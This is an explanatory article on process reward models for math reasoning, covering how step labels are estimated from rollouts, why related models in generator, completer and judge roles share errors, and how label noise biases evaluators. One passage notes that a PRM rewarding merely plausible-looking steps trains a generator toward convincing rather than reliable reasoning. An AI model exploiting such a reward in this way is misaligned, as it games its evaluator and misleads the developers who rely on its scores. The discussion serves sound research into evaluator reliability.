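# Circularity risks when step labels are estimated from rollouts of related models

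## Background: process reward models and labels made by rollout

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a language model (the generator) answers a problem by writing a chain of steps that ends in a final answer. An outcome reward model, the older design, gives the whole solution one score for how likely its final answer is to be right. A PRM takes the problem $x$ and the steps so far, $s_1,\dots,s_t$, and returns a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that step $t$ is correct.

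Training a PRM is ordinary classification. Given a solution of $K$ steps and a label $y_i$ for each, the developer adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right].$$

The PRM learns which steps are correct only from the labels $y_i$ and what its base model already contains. People wrote the first such labels, but other language models now commonly supply them, and those models are often closely related to the generator. Two related models may well be wrong about the same step. When that happens, the solution, the label and eventually the PRM's score all agree, and no part of the process detects the error.

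### Scoring steps and scoring answers

On hard problems, a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to check model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

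*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of supervising steps with supervising only final answers, and it used GSM8K. The two approaches gave similar rates of wrong final answers (14.8% for step supervision and 16.6% for final-answer supervision when both used reward models), but differed more in the quality of their reasoning. Reinforcement learning directly on final-answer correctness left at least one wrong step in 12.4% of right-answer solutions at best, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model reduced this error rate to 5.5%, apparently because the reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with outcome labels, even though it was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues warned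 that this agreement might be specific to GSM8K.

A finished PRM, called the evaluator when in use, has two uses. The first is choosing among samples. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Each solution's step scores must first be combined into a single number. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the lowest step score, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the step scores. A best-of-N score means little without two reference points, the accuracy of a plain majority vote over the same N answers and the share of problems on which at least one of the N is right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with eight samples, averaged over seven benchmarks, the majority vote was right on 66.2% of problems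 and at least one sample was right on 74.7%, so a perfect evaluator would have scored 8.5 points above the vote.

The evaluator also supplies rewards during training, giving the generator a reward after every step instead of one at the end, which makes it easier to assign credit to the right step. A common form of this reward, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. The same textbook warns that if the PRM rewards steps that merely look valid, training pushes the generator towards convincing text and away from reliable reasoning.

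Best-of-N counts only whether the chosen final answer is right, so an evaluator can do well on it while passing many bad steps. ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from their experts' annotations, tests the steps themselves. It holds 3,400 solutions. For each one the model under test must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Later steps do not count, because a valid deduction from a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If $a_{\text{err}}$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $a_{\text{cor}}$ the accuracy on correct ones, the ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

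$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}.$$

An evaluator that accepts nearly every solution gets a low F1, because F1 here is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one PRM accepted 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 13.7, whereas the plain average of the two rates is 50.6.

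ProcessBench probably under-represents the steps that are hardest to judge, because it leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of up to five expert annotators agreed. Of the twelve models that generated its solutions, eight are Qwen models from Alibaba and four are Llama models from Meta. Because its labels come from people, the benchmark is still outside evidence, meaning information about correctness that does not come from the models in the process or their relatives.

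### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato and colleagues used human annotators because they had no reliable way to check intermediate steps automatically. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. After dropping about a fifth of the data for low agreement or ambiguous problems, the team had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023, has 800,000 human step labels on solutions to MATH problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the standard example of human annotation, and treats such annotation as accurate but expensive and hard to extend.

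Researchers moved to automatic labels mainly because human labels are expensive; Zhang and colleagues call the cost of PRM800K's procedure prohibitive. Steps can also be hard for people to label. The experts who annotated ProcessBench hesitated over Olympiad problems whenever they were unsure of the right approach, and the organisers eventually gave them the reference solutions.

Wang and colleagues also argued that training data should fit the models being graded. PRM800K labels solutions that GPT-4 wrote, and they wanted to grade smaller open models whose solutions look different. Training on their own automatically labelled data gave better selection of MATH solutions than training on PRM800K. However, their dataset was also four times larger, so the comparison does not isolate fit, and Zhang and colleagues later got their best error-finding from PRM800K with far less data. If fit does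 matter, labels should be made on solutions from models close to the generator. Awkwardly, once a developer has such a model running, using it to make the labels is also the cheapest option.

### Labelling by rollout

Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues' method, replaces the annotator with a second language model and an answer key. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates that potential by trial. The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a solution by the generator, cut into steps. For step $i$, a model called the completer receives the problem and steps 1 to $i$ and writes the rest of the solution. It does this $N$ times with random sampling. Each continuation, or rollout, ends in an answer $a_j$, and a program compares the $N$ answers with the key. The hard label counts a step as correct if any rollout succeeds:

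$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

A solution from ProcessBench, by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, can serve as an example. The problem asks for the integer $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$; the answer is 152. The solution first recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, then correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step uses the identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, which is false (the sign should flip), and the fourth step arrives at $\cos 28^\circ$. Suppose a completer with $N = 8$ gave these results:

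| Step | Rollouts reaching 152 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cosine has period 360° | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2. 568° reduces to 208° | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3. False identity | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4. Result is cos 28° | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The human annotators marked step 3 as the first error. With hard labels, the first error is at step 4, because one rollout corrected the mistake. The soft label for step 3 is correctly low, but it doesn't determine what threshold should count as an error.

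Both labels depend on the probability $p$ that a rollout from the step reaches the right answer. The soft label estimates $p$ directly, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is at most 0.18 for eight rollouts. The hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p = 1/8$, this probability is 41% with four rollouts and 66% with eight, so more rollouts make a weak step more likely to be labelled 1. The evidence on which label to use is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference in the resulting evaluators, a later Google DeepMind project did better with soft labels, and Zhang and colleagues did better with hard labels after filtering their data.

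$p$ depends on both the step and the completer. A strong completer may reach the right answer after a bad step, and a weak one may fail after a good step, so changing the completer changes the labels even when the solution is the same. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. By this distinction, developers who train a PRM on rollout labels are using value-model labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the sampling model and often noisy.

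Math-Shepherd used models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to write 15 solutions each per training problem. The completer was LLemma-7B, a small open model for mathematics, which produced eight rollouts per step. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The team then trained PRMs with hard labels, using LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B and Mistral-7B as base models.

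Wang and colleagues used the PRM both to choose among solutions and to supply step rewards for training. When it chose among 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B, accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH was 44.5%, compared with 39.4% for majority voting and 40.4% for an outcome reward model. Training with its step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the full MATH test set from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for outcome rewards. The labels were good enough to be useful, and a hand check of 160 GSM8K steps put their accuracy at up to 86%. However, the MATH tests score final answers, so they give little indication of how many wrong steps the PRM approved.

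### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step of an $M$-step solution with $k$ rollouts per step takes $kM$ rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about $k\log_2 M$ with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. Because a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, OmegaPRM uses binary search to find that error. Given a solution with a wrong answer, the completer generates rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. With 16 steps and eight rollouts at each point, the search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128.

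The search also keeps its rollouts in a tree and uses them as new solutions to label. It favours rollouts that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded, on the theory that these contain avoidable mistakes an evaluator should learn to catch. Luo and colleagues report getting 75 times as many labels from the same amount of computation, and they trained on 1.5 million of them.

Luo and colleagues state their search's premise: "Assuming no false positives or negatives". A false positive here is a wrong step that gets a positive label, and a false negative is a correct step that gets a negative one. The premise matters more for halving than for step-by-step labelling, where a mistaken label at one step does not affect the others. In a 16-step solution whose first error is at step 5, if one rollout from step 8 happens to repair the error, the search moves to steps 9 to 16 and never returns,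 so steps 5 to 8 all count as correct. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such cases by removing questions that were too easy or too hard for the model, and they list the remaining noise as a limitation whose effect they could not determine.

In their headline result, Google's Gemini Pro went from 51% to 69.4% on the 500-problem MATH subset when the PRM weighted a vote over 64 samples. An unweighted vote over 64 samples already reached 67.2%, so the PRM accounts for about two points of the gain.

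Rollout scoring is still in use. *ProcessThinker* (2026) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, without a separate PRM. During reinforcement learning, it scores each partial solution by how often the model reaches the known answer when continuing from there, then averages those scores into a reward.

### One family in every role

The procedure has several places for a language model, and nothing in it requires the models to be unrelated. The generator writes the solutions. A completer finishes them. A judge, meaning a model that someone asks directly whether a step is correct, may replace or check the completer. The PRM itself starts from a base model with habits of its own. Three projects filled these roles as follows:

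| Role | Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues) | OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen PRMs (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 7B and 13B models tuned on GSM8K and MATH | Gemini Pro tuned on mathematics | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math |
| Completer | LLemma-7B | the same model | Qwen2.5-Math |
| Judge | none | none | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Base of the PRM | LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B, Mistral-7B | a pretrained checkpoint | Qwen2.5-Math |

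OmegaPRM uses the same model as generator and completer by design, since the rollouts become the next solutions to label. Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen team, come closest to using related models in every role. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. Qwen models of the corresponding size then did eight rollouts per step, and another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as judge. The PRM was itself initialized from a Qwen model, and in the best-of-8 test it chose among solutions written by another Qwen model. Each choice is sensible on its own, because the models were good at mathematics and the team had ready access to them.

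The circularity can also repeat across training rounds. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe PRM development as a loop in which the evaluator improves the generator, which then supplies the next round of data. From the second round on, the solutions come from a generator that has already adapted to the evaluator's mistakes.

### Three grades of dependence

How much harm relatedness does depends on what else the labels rest on. Rollouts checked against an answer key depend on the models least. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of training with little human input, says they remain "anchored to the final target". Suppose the completer in the cosine example is as prone to the false identity as the generator. Its rollouts from the wrong third step end at 28, but the key is 152, so the step is correctly labeled wrong. Rollouts from the sound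 second step may also apply the false identity and end at 28, so the shared mistake can still cause a correct step to be labeled wrong. The key also cannot catch a mistake that leaves the final answer correct. On Omni-MATH, half of all solutions with correct answers contained such a mistake.

A judge without an answer key cannot compare the final answer with the correct one. If it also accepts the false identity, it passes the third step, and the wrong final answer does not expose the mistake. A judge from another model family might catch the error, but that depends on whether it makes different mistakes.

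Dependence is greatest when a model scores its own answers. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which a model writes several answers, scores them, and then trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Other researchers have applied the idea to single steps of mathematical solutions. A false mathematical identity that the model both uses and scores as correct can then become more frequent with each round of training. Yang and colleagues argue that feedback grows more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. This is a general judgement from a survey, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

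Developers cannot always choose the safest arrangement. As Luo and colleagues point out, rollout labelling works only when each question has a known answer, which open-ended tasks lack.

The risk of circularity in a particular set of models depends on whether the labeller (the completer or judge that supplies the labels) errs on the same steps as the generator, and whether the evaluator learns those errors. Scattered label errors reduce accuracy but give the evaluator little pattern to learn. If the labels consistently approve the false cosine identity, however, the evaluator can learn to approve it too, and will then give high scores to solutions it should reject.

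## Which of the completer's mistakes end up in the labels

Hard labels go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong step that counts as correct because some rollout reached the right answer anyway. A false rejection is a correct step that counts as wrong because no rollout did. Changing the number of rollouts mostly swaps one kind of error for the other. Suppose a completer rescues a particular wrong step with probability 0.1, and can finish from a particular correct but difficult step with probability 0.05. All $N$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, which gives:

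| Rollouts per step | Wrong step accepted ($p = 0.1$) | Correct step rejected ($p = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Soft labels still rank this pair of steps incorrectly. As $N$ grows, they converge to 0.1 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one, so the evaluator is trained to score the wrong step higher. More rollouts reduce sampling noise but not the bias that comes from what this completer can and cannot do.

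Requiring more than one success doesn't help much either. With 16 rollouts, requiring three successes instead of one cuts acceptance of the wrong step from 81% to 21%, but it raises rejection of the correct step from 44% to 96%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, tried stricter thresholds on 565,000 solutions to problems with images, again with 16 rollouts per step, and tested the resulting PRMs against human step labels. For one PRM, step-level F1 fell from 65.1 with one required success to 64.3 with two and 63.0 with three. They attribute the drop to hard but valid steps being labeled negative under a stricter threshold.

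The direction of the bias depends on what the completer does with the step it receives:

| Situation | What the rollouts do | Hard label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, and the completer builds on it | Miss the key | Wrong | Yes |
| Wrong step, and the completer repairs it | Some match the key | Correct | No |
| Flawed step that leaves the answer intact | Match the key | Correct | No |
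| Correct step the completer cannot use | Miss the key | Wrong | No |
| Completer has memorised the answer | Match the key from any step | Correct | Only if the step is correct |
| The key itself is wrong | Reach the true answer and miss the key | Wrong | Only if the step is wrong |

### Wrong steps the completer builds on

Rollout labelling works best when a mistake changes the final answer and the completer builds on it without correcting it. Rollouts that carry the mistake forward then fail to match the reference answer, as with the false cosine identity, even if the completer is prone to the same mistake. On such steps, a completer from the generator's own family works as well as an unrelated one.

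This requires that wrong work usually leads to a wrong final answer. If the answer is one of four options, a rollout that ends in a guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight such rollouts is right 90% of the time.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by the model Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the attempts it shows, the continuations' success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. A rollout labeller treats that drop as the location of the error.

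The drop marks the point after which the model rarely recovers, which may not be the step a reader would call the mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared the two for agents, models that carry out a task over many actions. Model judges marked the step where a failed run went wrong, and at least 16 rollouts on each side of that step measured the chance of success. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the chance did not fall. The judges tended to mark the step where a wrong idea appears in the text or where the agent acts on it, while the chance of success usually began to fall earlier. Rollouts and judges can therefore disagree systematically even with many samples on both sides of the step, though the comparison doesn't show which method was right, because the judges' marks are not ground truth.

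### Wrong steps the completer repairs

A completer that notices the mistake may correct it openly or continue with the right value without mentioning the mistake. Either way, the rollout's final answer matches the key, and the wrong step is labeled correct.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by Xie and colleagues, gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and ends at 484 instead of 40. A completer that factorises 481 will easily recover. Their PRM, trained on plain rollout labels, gave the false step 88.9 out of 100. Their remedy is a judge that discards rollouts which explicitly revise the step, but it cannot detect rollouts that correct the error without saying so.

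Models repair some kinds of mistake more readily than others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used hand-annotated errors by three models, now old, on four datasets. The models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, more often when they had reason to expect an error, and more often when the earlier text held evidence of the correct value. If a step miscopies a number from the problem statement, the completer can still find the correct number there. Rollout labelling will therefore tend to mark steps with miscopied numbers as correct, and a PRM can learn a class of mistakes much more easily than scattered noise.

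Silent repair, in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it without saying so, may be uncommon unless the question was in the model's training data. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for silent repairs in models' own solutions, and the only ones found were probably due to such contamination. A completer's situation is somewhat different, since the mistake it receives is often another model's. Still, a silent repair is a reason to suspect that the answer was in the completer's training data.

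### Why a better repairer can give worse labels

Rollouts can distinguish wrong steps from correct ones only to the extent that the completer's success rate differs between them. An experiment in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to recover from mistakes shrinks this difference. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model practised continuing from the openings of its own failed solutions, while another practised on ordinary problems of medium difficulty. The two copies then scored about equally well, averaging 44.5% and 44.0% over five mathematics benchmarks.

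The team then took 131 MATH questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model received the opening of one of its own wrong solutions, or of one of its own correct solutions, and continued it 32 times. With the first 30% of the solution given, the success rates were:

| Model | No opening given | Opening of a wrong solution | Opening of a correct solution | Difference between openings |
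|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 points |
| Practised on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 points |
| Practised recovering | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |

The model trained to recover from mistakes is a slightly better solver than the one trained on medium-difficulty problems, but would make a much worse labeller. Wrong openings hurt it less, and correct openings helped it less because it was more likely to depart from correct reasoning. The first 30% of a wrong solution doesn't always contain the mistake, so the differences at the wrong steps themselves are probably larger for all three. These results come from a single small model, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in larger ones.

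A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how often it will repair mistakes. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted the reasoning of 15 open models with a passage of the same model's reasoning about a different question. They used mathematics problems that all 15 models solved eight times out of eight without the interruption. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best benchmark average at 82.6%, got the right answer only 33.4% of the time after being interrupted. Qwen3-1.7B, with an average of 59.9%, did so 98.4% of the time. These numbers are only a proxy for how often models repair mathematical mistakes, because the inserted passages were irrelevant rather than false steps.

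Li and Goyal also found that student models trained on a teacher's solutions inherited the teacher's weakness at recovering from mistakes, even when the training data contained only correct solutions. Two models with a common teacher may therefore resemble each other in which mistakes they can recover from, as well as in which mistakes they make.

### Flawed steps that leave the answer intact

Some wrong steps don't affect the final answer. For example, a solution might prove a claim only for even numbers and then use it for all numbers. If the claim is also true for odd numbers, rollouts from that step can reach the right answer without repairing the proof, so the step is labeled correct. Changing the completer won't help, and extra rollouts will only make the wrong label look more certain.

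In *SCAN*, a project on cleaning up rollout labels, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) single this out as noise that rollouts cannot handle, because the method assumes that a right answer implies right steps. The final steps of any right-answer solution are especially unlikely to be rejected, because by then the completer has little left to do except repeat the answer. The expert annotations in ProcessBench showed that such solutions are a large share of the data on hard problems.

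Ding and colleagues also sorted 60 errors from ProcessBench by type and counted how many their finished PRM detected. It detected 15 of 20 calculation errors, 10 of 20 conceptual errors and 9 of 20 logical errors such as unjustified steps. One would expect this if the labels mainly reflect whether an error changes the answer, since an arithmetic slip nearly always does and a missing justification often doesn't. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just 20 errors of each type.

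### Correct steps the completer cannot use

A valid step gets a score of zero if the completer doesn't know how to continue from it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled several new continuations from the last valid segment before a solution failed. Some of these segments led to a correct answer at least once, while for others every continuation failed. A rollout labeller would call the latter segments wrong and place the first error too early.

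Li and Goyal tested how much good partial work helps a model on problems beyond its reach. They used ten models and problems that each model solved at most once in eight attempts, supplied 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and let the weaker model finish. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, success rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. If the average chance of success is 9.2%, eight rollouts all fail at least 46% of the time, and more often when the successes come from a few easier problems. At 3.0%, they all fail at least 78% of the time. Success rates were higher on coding problems, up to 47.3%, but most of the reasoning supplied for those problems already contained the answer.

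Qwen3-1.7B was trained on outputs from the much larger Qwen3-235B, but it gained no more from that model's partial reasoning than from other models'. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a small completer can use a large generator's steps just because both models are from the same family.

False rejections of this kind penalise steps that call for a technique the completer lacks, so an evaluator that learns from them may come to mark down valid but unusual approaches. Ordinary steps can be marked down too. In another example from Xie and colleagues, the PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave only 40.3 out of 100 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to decimal 23, right after giving 90.8 to a similar conversion. They attribute the low score to failed rollouts.

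### Memorised answers and wrong keys

If the completer has memorised the answer to a question, it can produce that answer from any starting point, so every step passes. Checking against the answer key doesn't catch this, because the memorised answer matches the key.

However, knowing the question also has a legitimate benefit, because the completer then fails less often from correct steps. While building Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-70B on the GSM8K training set, on the same set without the questions they were about to label, and on an enlarged version of the full training set. They then compared each model's labels with human labels. The model that had not seen the questions did markedly worse, and they concluded that completers should see the questions in advance.

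Judging a completer by its overall agreement with human labels is risky. If most steps in the sample are correct, a completer that reaches the right answer from every step, even the wrong ones, can score well. Memorisation makes the labels less accurate on wrong steps, and an average over all steps can hide this. Agreement on wrong steps alone would be more informative.

A wrong answer key reverses the labels. Rollouts from sound steps reach the true answer but don't match the key, so a correct solution is labeled "wrong" from its first step. A rollout that reaches the key's wrong answer by mistake counts as a success. Better completers make this worse because they reach the true answer more reliably. Ding and colleagues may have had this problem when they added subsets of synthetic problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. Their evaluator became significantly worse, and they suspect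 that many of the added problems were unsolvable or had incorrect reference answers. If a strong completer never matches the key on a question that seems to be of ordinary difficulty, the key may be wrong. Someone then has to check the question, since a problem that is too hard for the completer produces the same pattern.

### How rollout labels compare with human labels

Math-Shepherd reports the most favourable measurement. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand, and 86% of the hard labels matched theirs when LLaMA2-70B completed four rollouts per step. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false acceptances. This fits the arithmetic at the start of this section for easy problems, where few correct steps are still mislabelled and each extra rollout gives the completer another chance to recover from a wrong one. Soft labels kept moving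 closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Rollouts by LLaMA2-13B reached 85% accuracy, compared with 61% to 76% for the older approach of matching each step against a reference solution.

There are several reasons not to expect 86% accuracy elsewhere. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about five points either way. GSM8K is easy, and the completer had trained on an enlarged version of the same questions. The labels in Math-Shepherd itself came from a different setup, with the smaller LLemma-7B and eight rollouts per step. Accuracy also depends on the mix of steps. If 86% of the sampled steps were correct, a labeller that approved everything would also have scored 86%.

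Ding and colleagues ran a larger test on harder material. Four completers, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5-Math, labelled the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions with eight rollouts per step. They compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error that the human experts had marked. Each completer also answered every question 16 times from scratch to measure its success rate on that question.

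Labels that put the error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved, as one would expect if it could not use the correct steps. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that put the error too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, while for Llama they were spread more evenly. On questions with high success rates, most late labels were only slightly late. The completer could repair the mistake for a step or two, until the solution had gone too far wrong.

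Overall, the cleanest labels came from questions the completer usually solved. This is compatible with the finding that better repairers label worse, because a high success rate also removes false rejections, and on ProcessBench that outweighed the additional repairs. Ding and colleagues expect the repairs to outweigh it on very easy questions, where a strong model recovers from any mistake. They think the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem, and they use its success rate on the question to correct the labels.

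Without correction, the labels were wrong for 51.8% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as completer and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures count whole solutions, which is a stricter standard than counting steps. If 90% of step labels were right and the errors were independent, about 41% of five-step solutions would contain a wrong label. ProcessBench solutions all come from Qwen and Llama models, so each completer labelled some solutions from its own model family and some from the other. The totals combine both groups, so they cannot show how much of the noise arises because the completer is related to the model that wrote the solution.

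Xie and colleagues tested completers that were unrelated to the generator. They used seven Qwen2.5 models on part of the PRM800K test set, where GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labelled the steps. The completers' hard labels were right for 61% to 67% of the steps. The F1 scores varied much more, and the three general-purpose models had the lowest.

To interpret this, one needs to know whether F1 measures success at finding wrong steps or at finding correct ones. Xie and colleagues do not state it, but their numbers point to wrong steps. Their judge filter can only turn acceptances into rejections. With the 7B general model it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% and F1 from 0.521 to 0.685, and that combination would require more correct steps to pass than before if F1 measured success at finding correct steps. On the other reading, with accuracy $a$, the share of all steps that were wrong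 and got the label "wrong" is

$$\frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)},$$

and the rest of the accuracy comes from correct steps that passed. The last two columns of this table follow from that formula:

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong steps rejected (share of all steps) | Correct steps accepted (share of all steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
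| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |

The smallest mathematics model and the 32B general model differ by only 2.4 points in accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes. The small model caught nearly twice as many wrong steps, while the large one passed many more of the correct ones. An evaluator trained on the small model's labels would probably be too strict, and one trained on the large model's labels too lenient. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference and think the two sets of labels roughly interchangeable.

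The same figures imply that between 40% and 59% of the steps in the test set are wrong. Approving every step would therefore be 41% to 60% accurate, so the general models' rollouts may have added little. The generator came from an unrelated family, so even a completer with no ties to the generator can produce very noisy labels.

### Low rollout scores as a warning

The soft label carries information that the hard label throws away. A step with one success in 16 and a step with 16 in 16 both count as correct, but the first deserves much less trust. Li and colleagues work out how much less. They call a step reliable if its true success probability $p$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, and describe their uncertainty about $p$ beforehand by a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts, the probability that the step is unreliable is

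$$\eta(k) = \Pr(p < \tau \mid k) = I_\tau(a+k,\; b+N-k),$$

where $I_\tau$ is the cumulative distribution function of the updated Beta distribution, evaluated at $\tau$. It always falls as $k$ rises. Take $N = 16$, a threshold of 0.25, and a starting assumption that all values of $p$ are equally likely ($a = b = 1$). One success then leaves a 95% chance that the step is unreliable, four successes leave 43%, and eight leave about 1%.

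"Unreliable" here refers to the completer's chance of success, not to whether the step is wrong. A low score may come from a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs, or from a correct step from which it seldom reaches the right answer. This is why relabelling low-scoring steps as wrong made Li and colleagues' PRMs worse. Leaving such steps out or giving them less weight is safer.

Li and colleagues tested this by training on selected quarters of their data. A random quarter gave an F1 of 63.4. The quarter with the lowest average scores gave 64.2, helped by the fact that it contained more steps with the label "wrong", which are scarce in these data (3.6% of all steps). A quarter chosen for solutions that mix accepted and rejected steps gave 64.7. Keeping only the solutions whose accepted steps had the highest scores gave 62.8, worse than random, presumably because such solutions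 contain few errors to learn from. The best selection ranked each solution by

$$\left(q(1-q) + 0.05\right) R,$$

where $q$ is the share of its steps that the labels accept and $R$ is the average score of those accepted steps. That quarter gave 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 from the full data. For this PRM a tenth of the data, chosen in the same way, did equally well. A second PRM, built on a different base model, needed a quarter to match its full-data result.

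The score can flag a label only when the rollouts disagree. All 16 rollouts can succeed after a flawed step if the flaw doesn't change the final answer or if the completer has memorised that answer.

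## Choosing the model that does the rollouts

A rollout label measures one model's chance of finishing a solution correctly, so *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution relative to a particular language model. A PRM's input doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution, so the PRM learns the success rates of whichever model ran the rollouts for its labels.

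### The gap between completer and generator

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution, $q_C$ the completer's chance of success from that point, and $q_G$ the chance of the generator now in use. Then

$$r - q_G = (r - q_C) + (q_C - q_G).$$

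The first term is the PRM's error about the completer, which more data and better training can reduce. The second is the gap between the two models, which training on the completer's labels does not narrow.

Suppose a strong completer succeeds from 80% of partial solutions and the generator from 50%. A PRM that has learned the completer's success rates perfectly still overestimates the generator by 30 points on average. This matters most when a developer treats the score as a probability. Park and colleagues, for example, use it to decide how many solutions to sample. A model with success rate $p$ needs

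$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, rounded up, to have a chance $C$ of producing at least one right answer. For $C = 95\%$, that is two samples at $p = 0.8$ and five at $p = 0.5$. A developer who believes the 80% draws two samples, and the generator then produces a right answer only 75% of the time.

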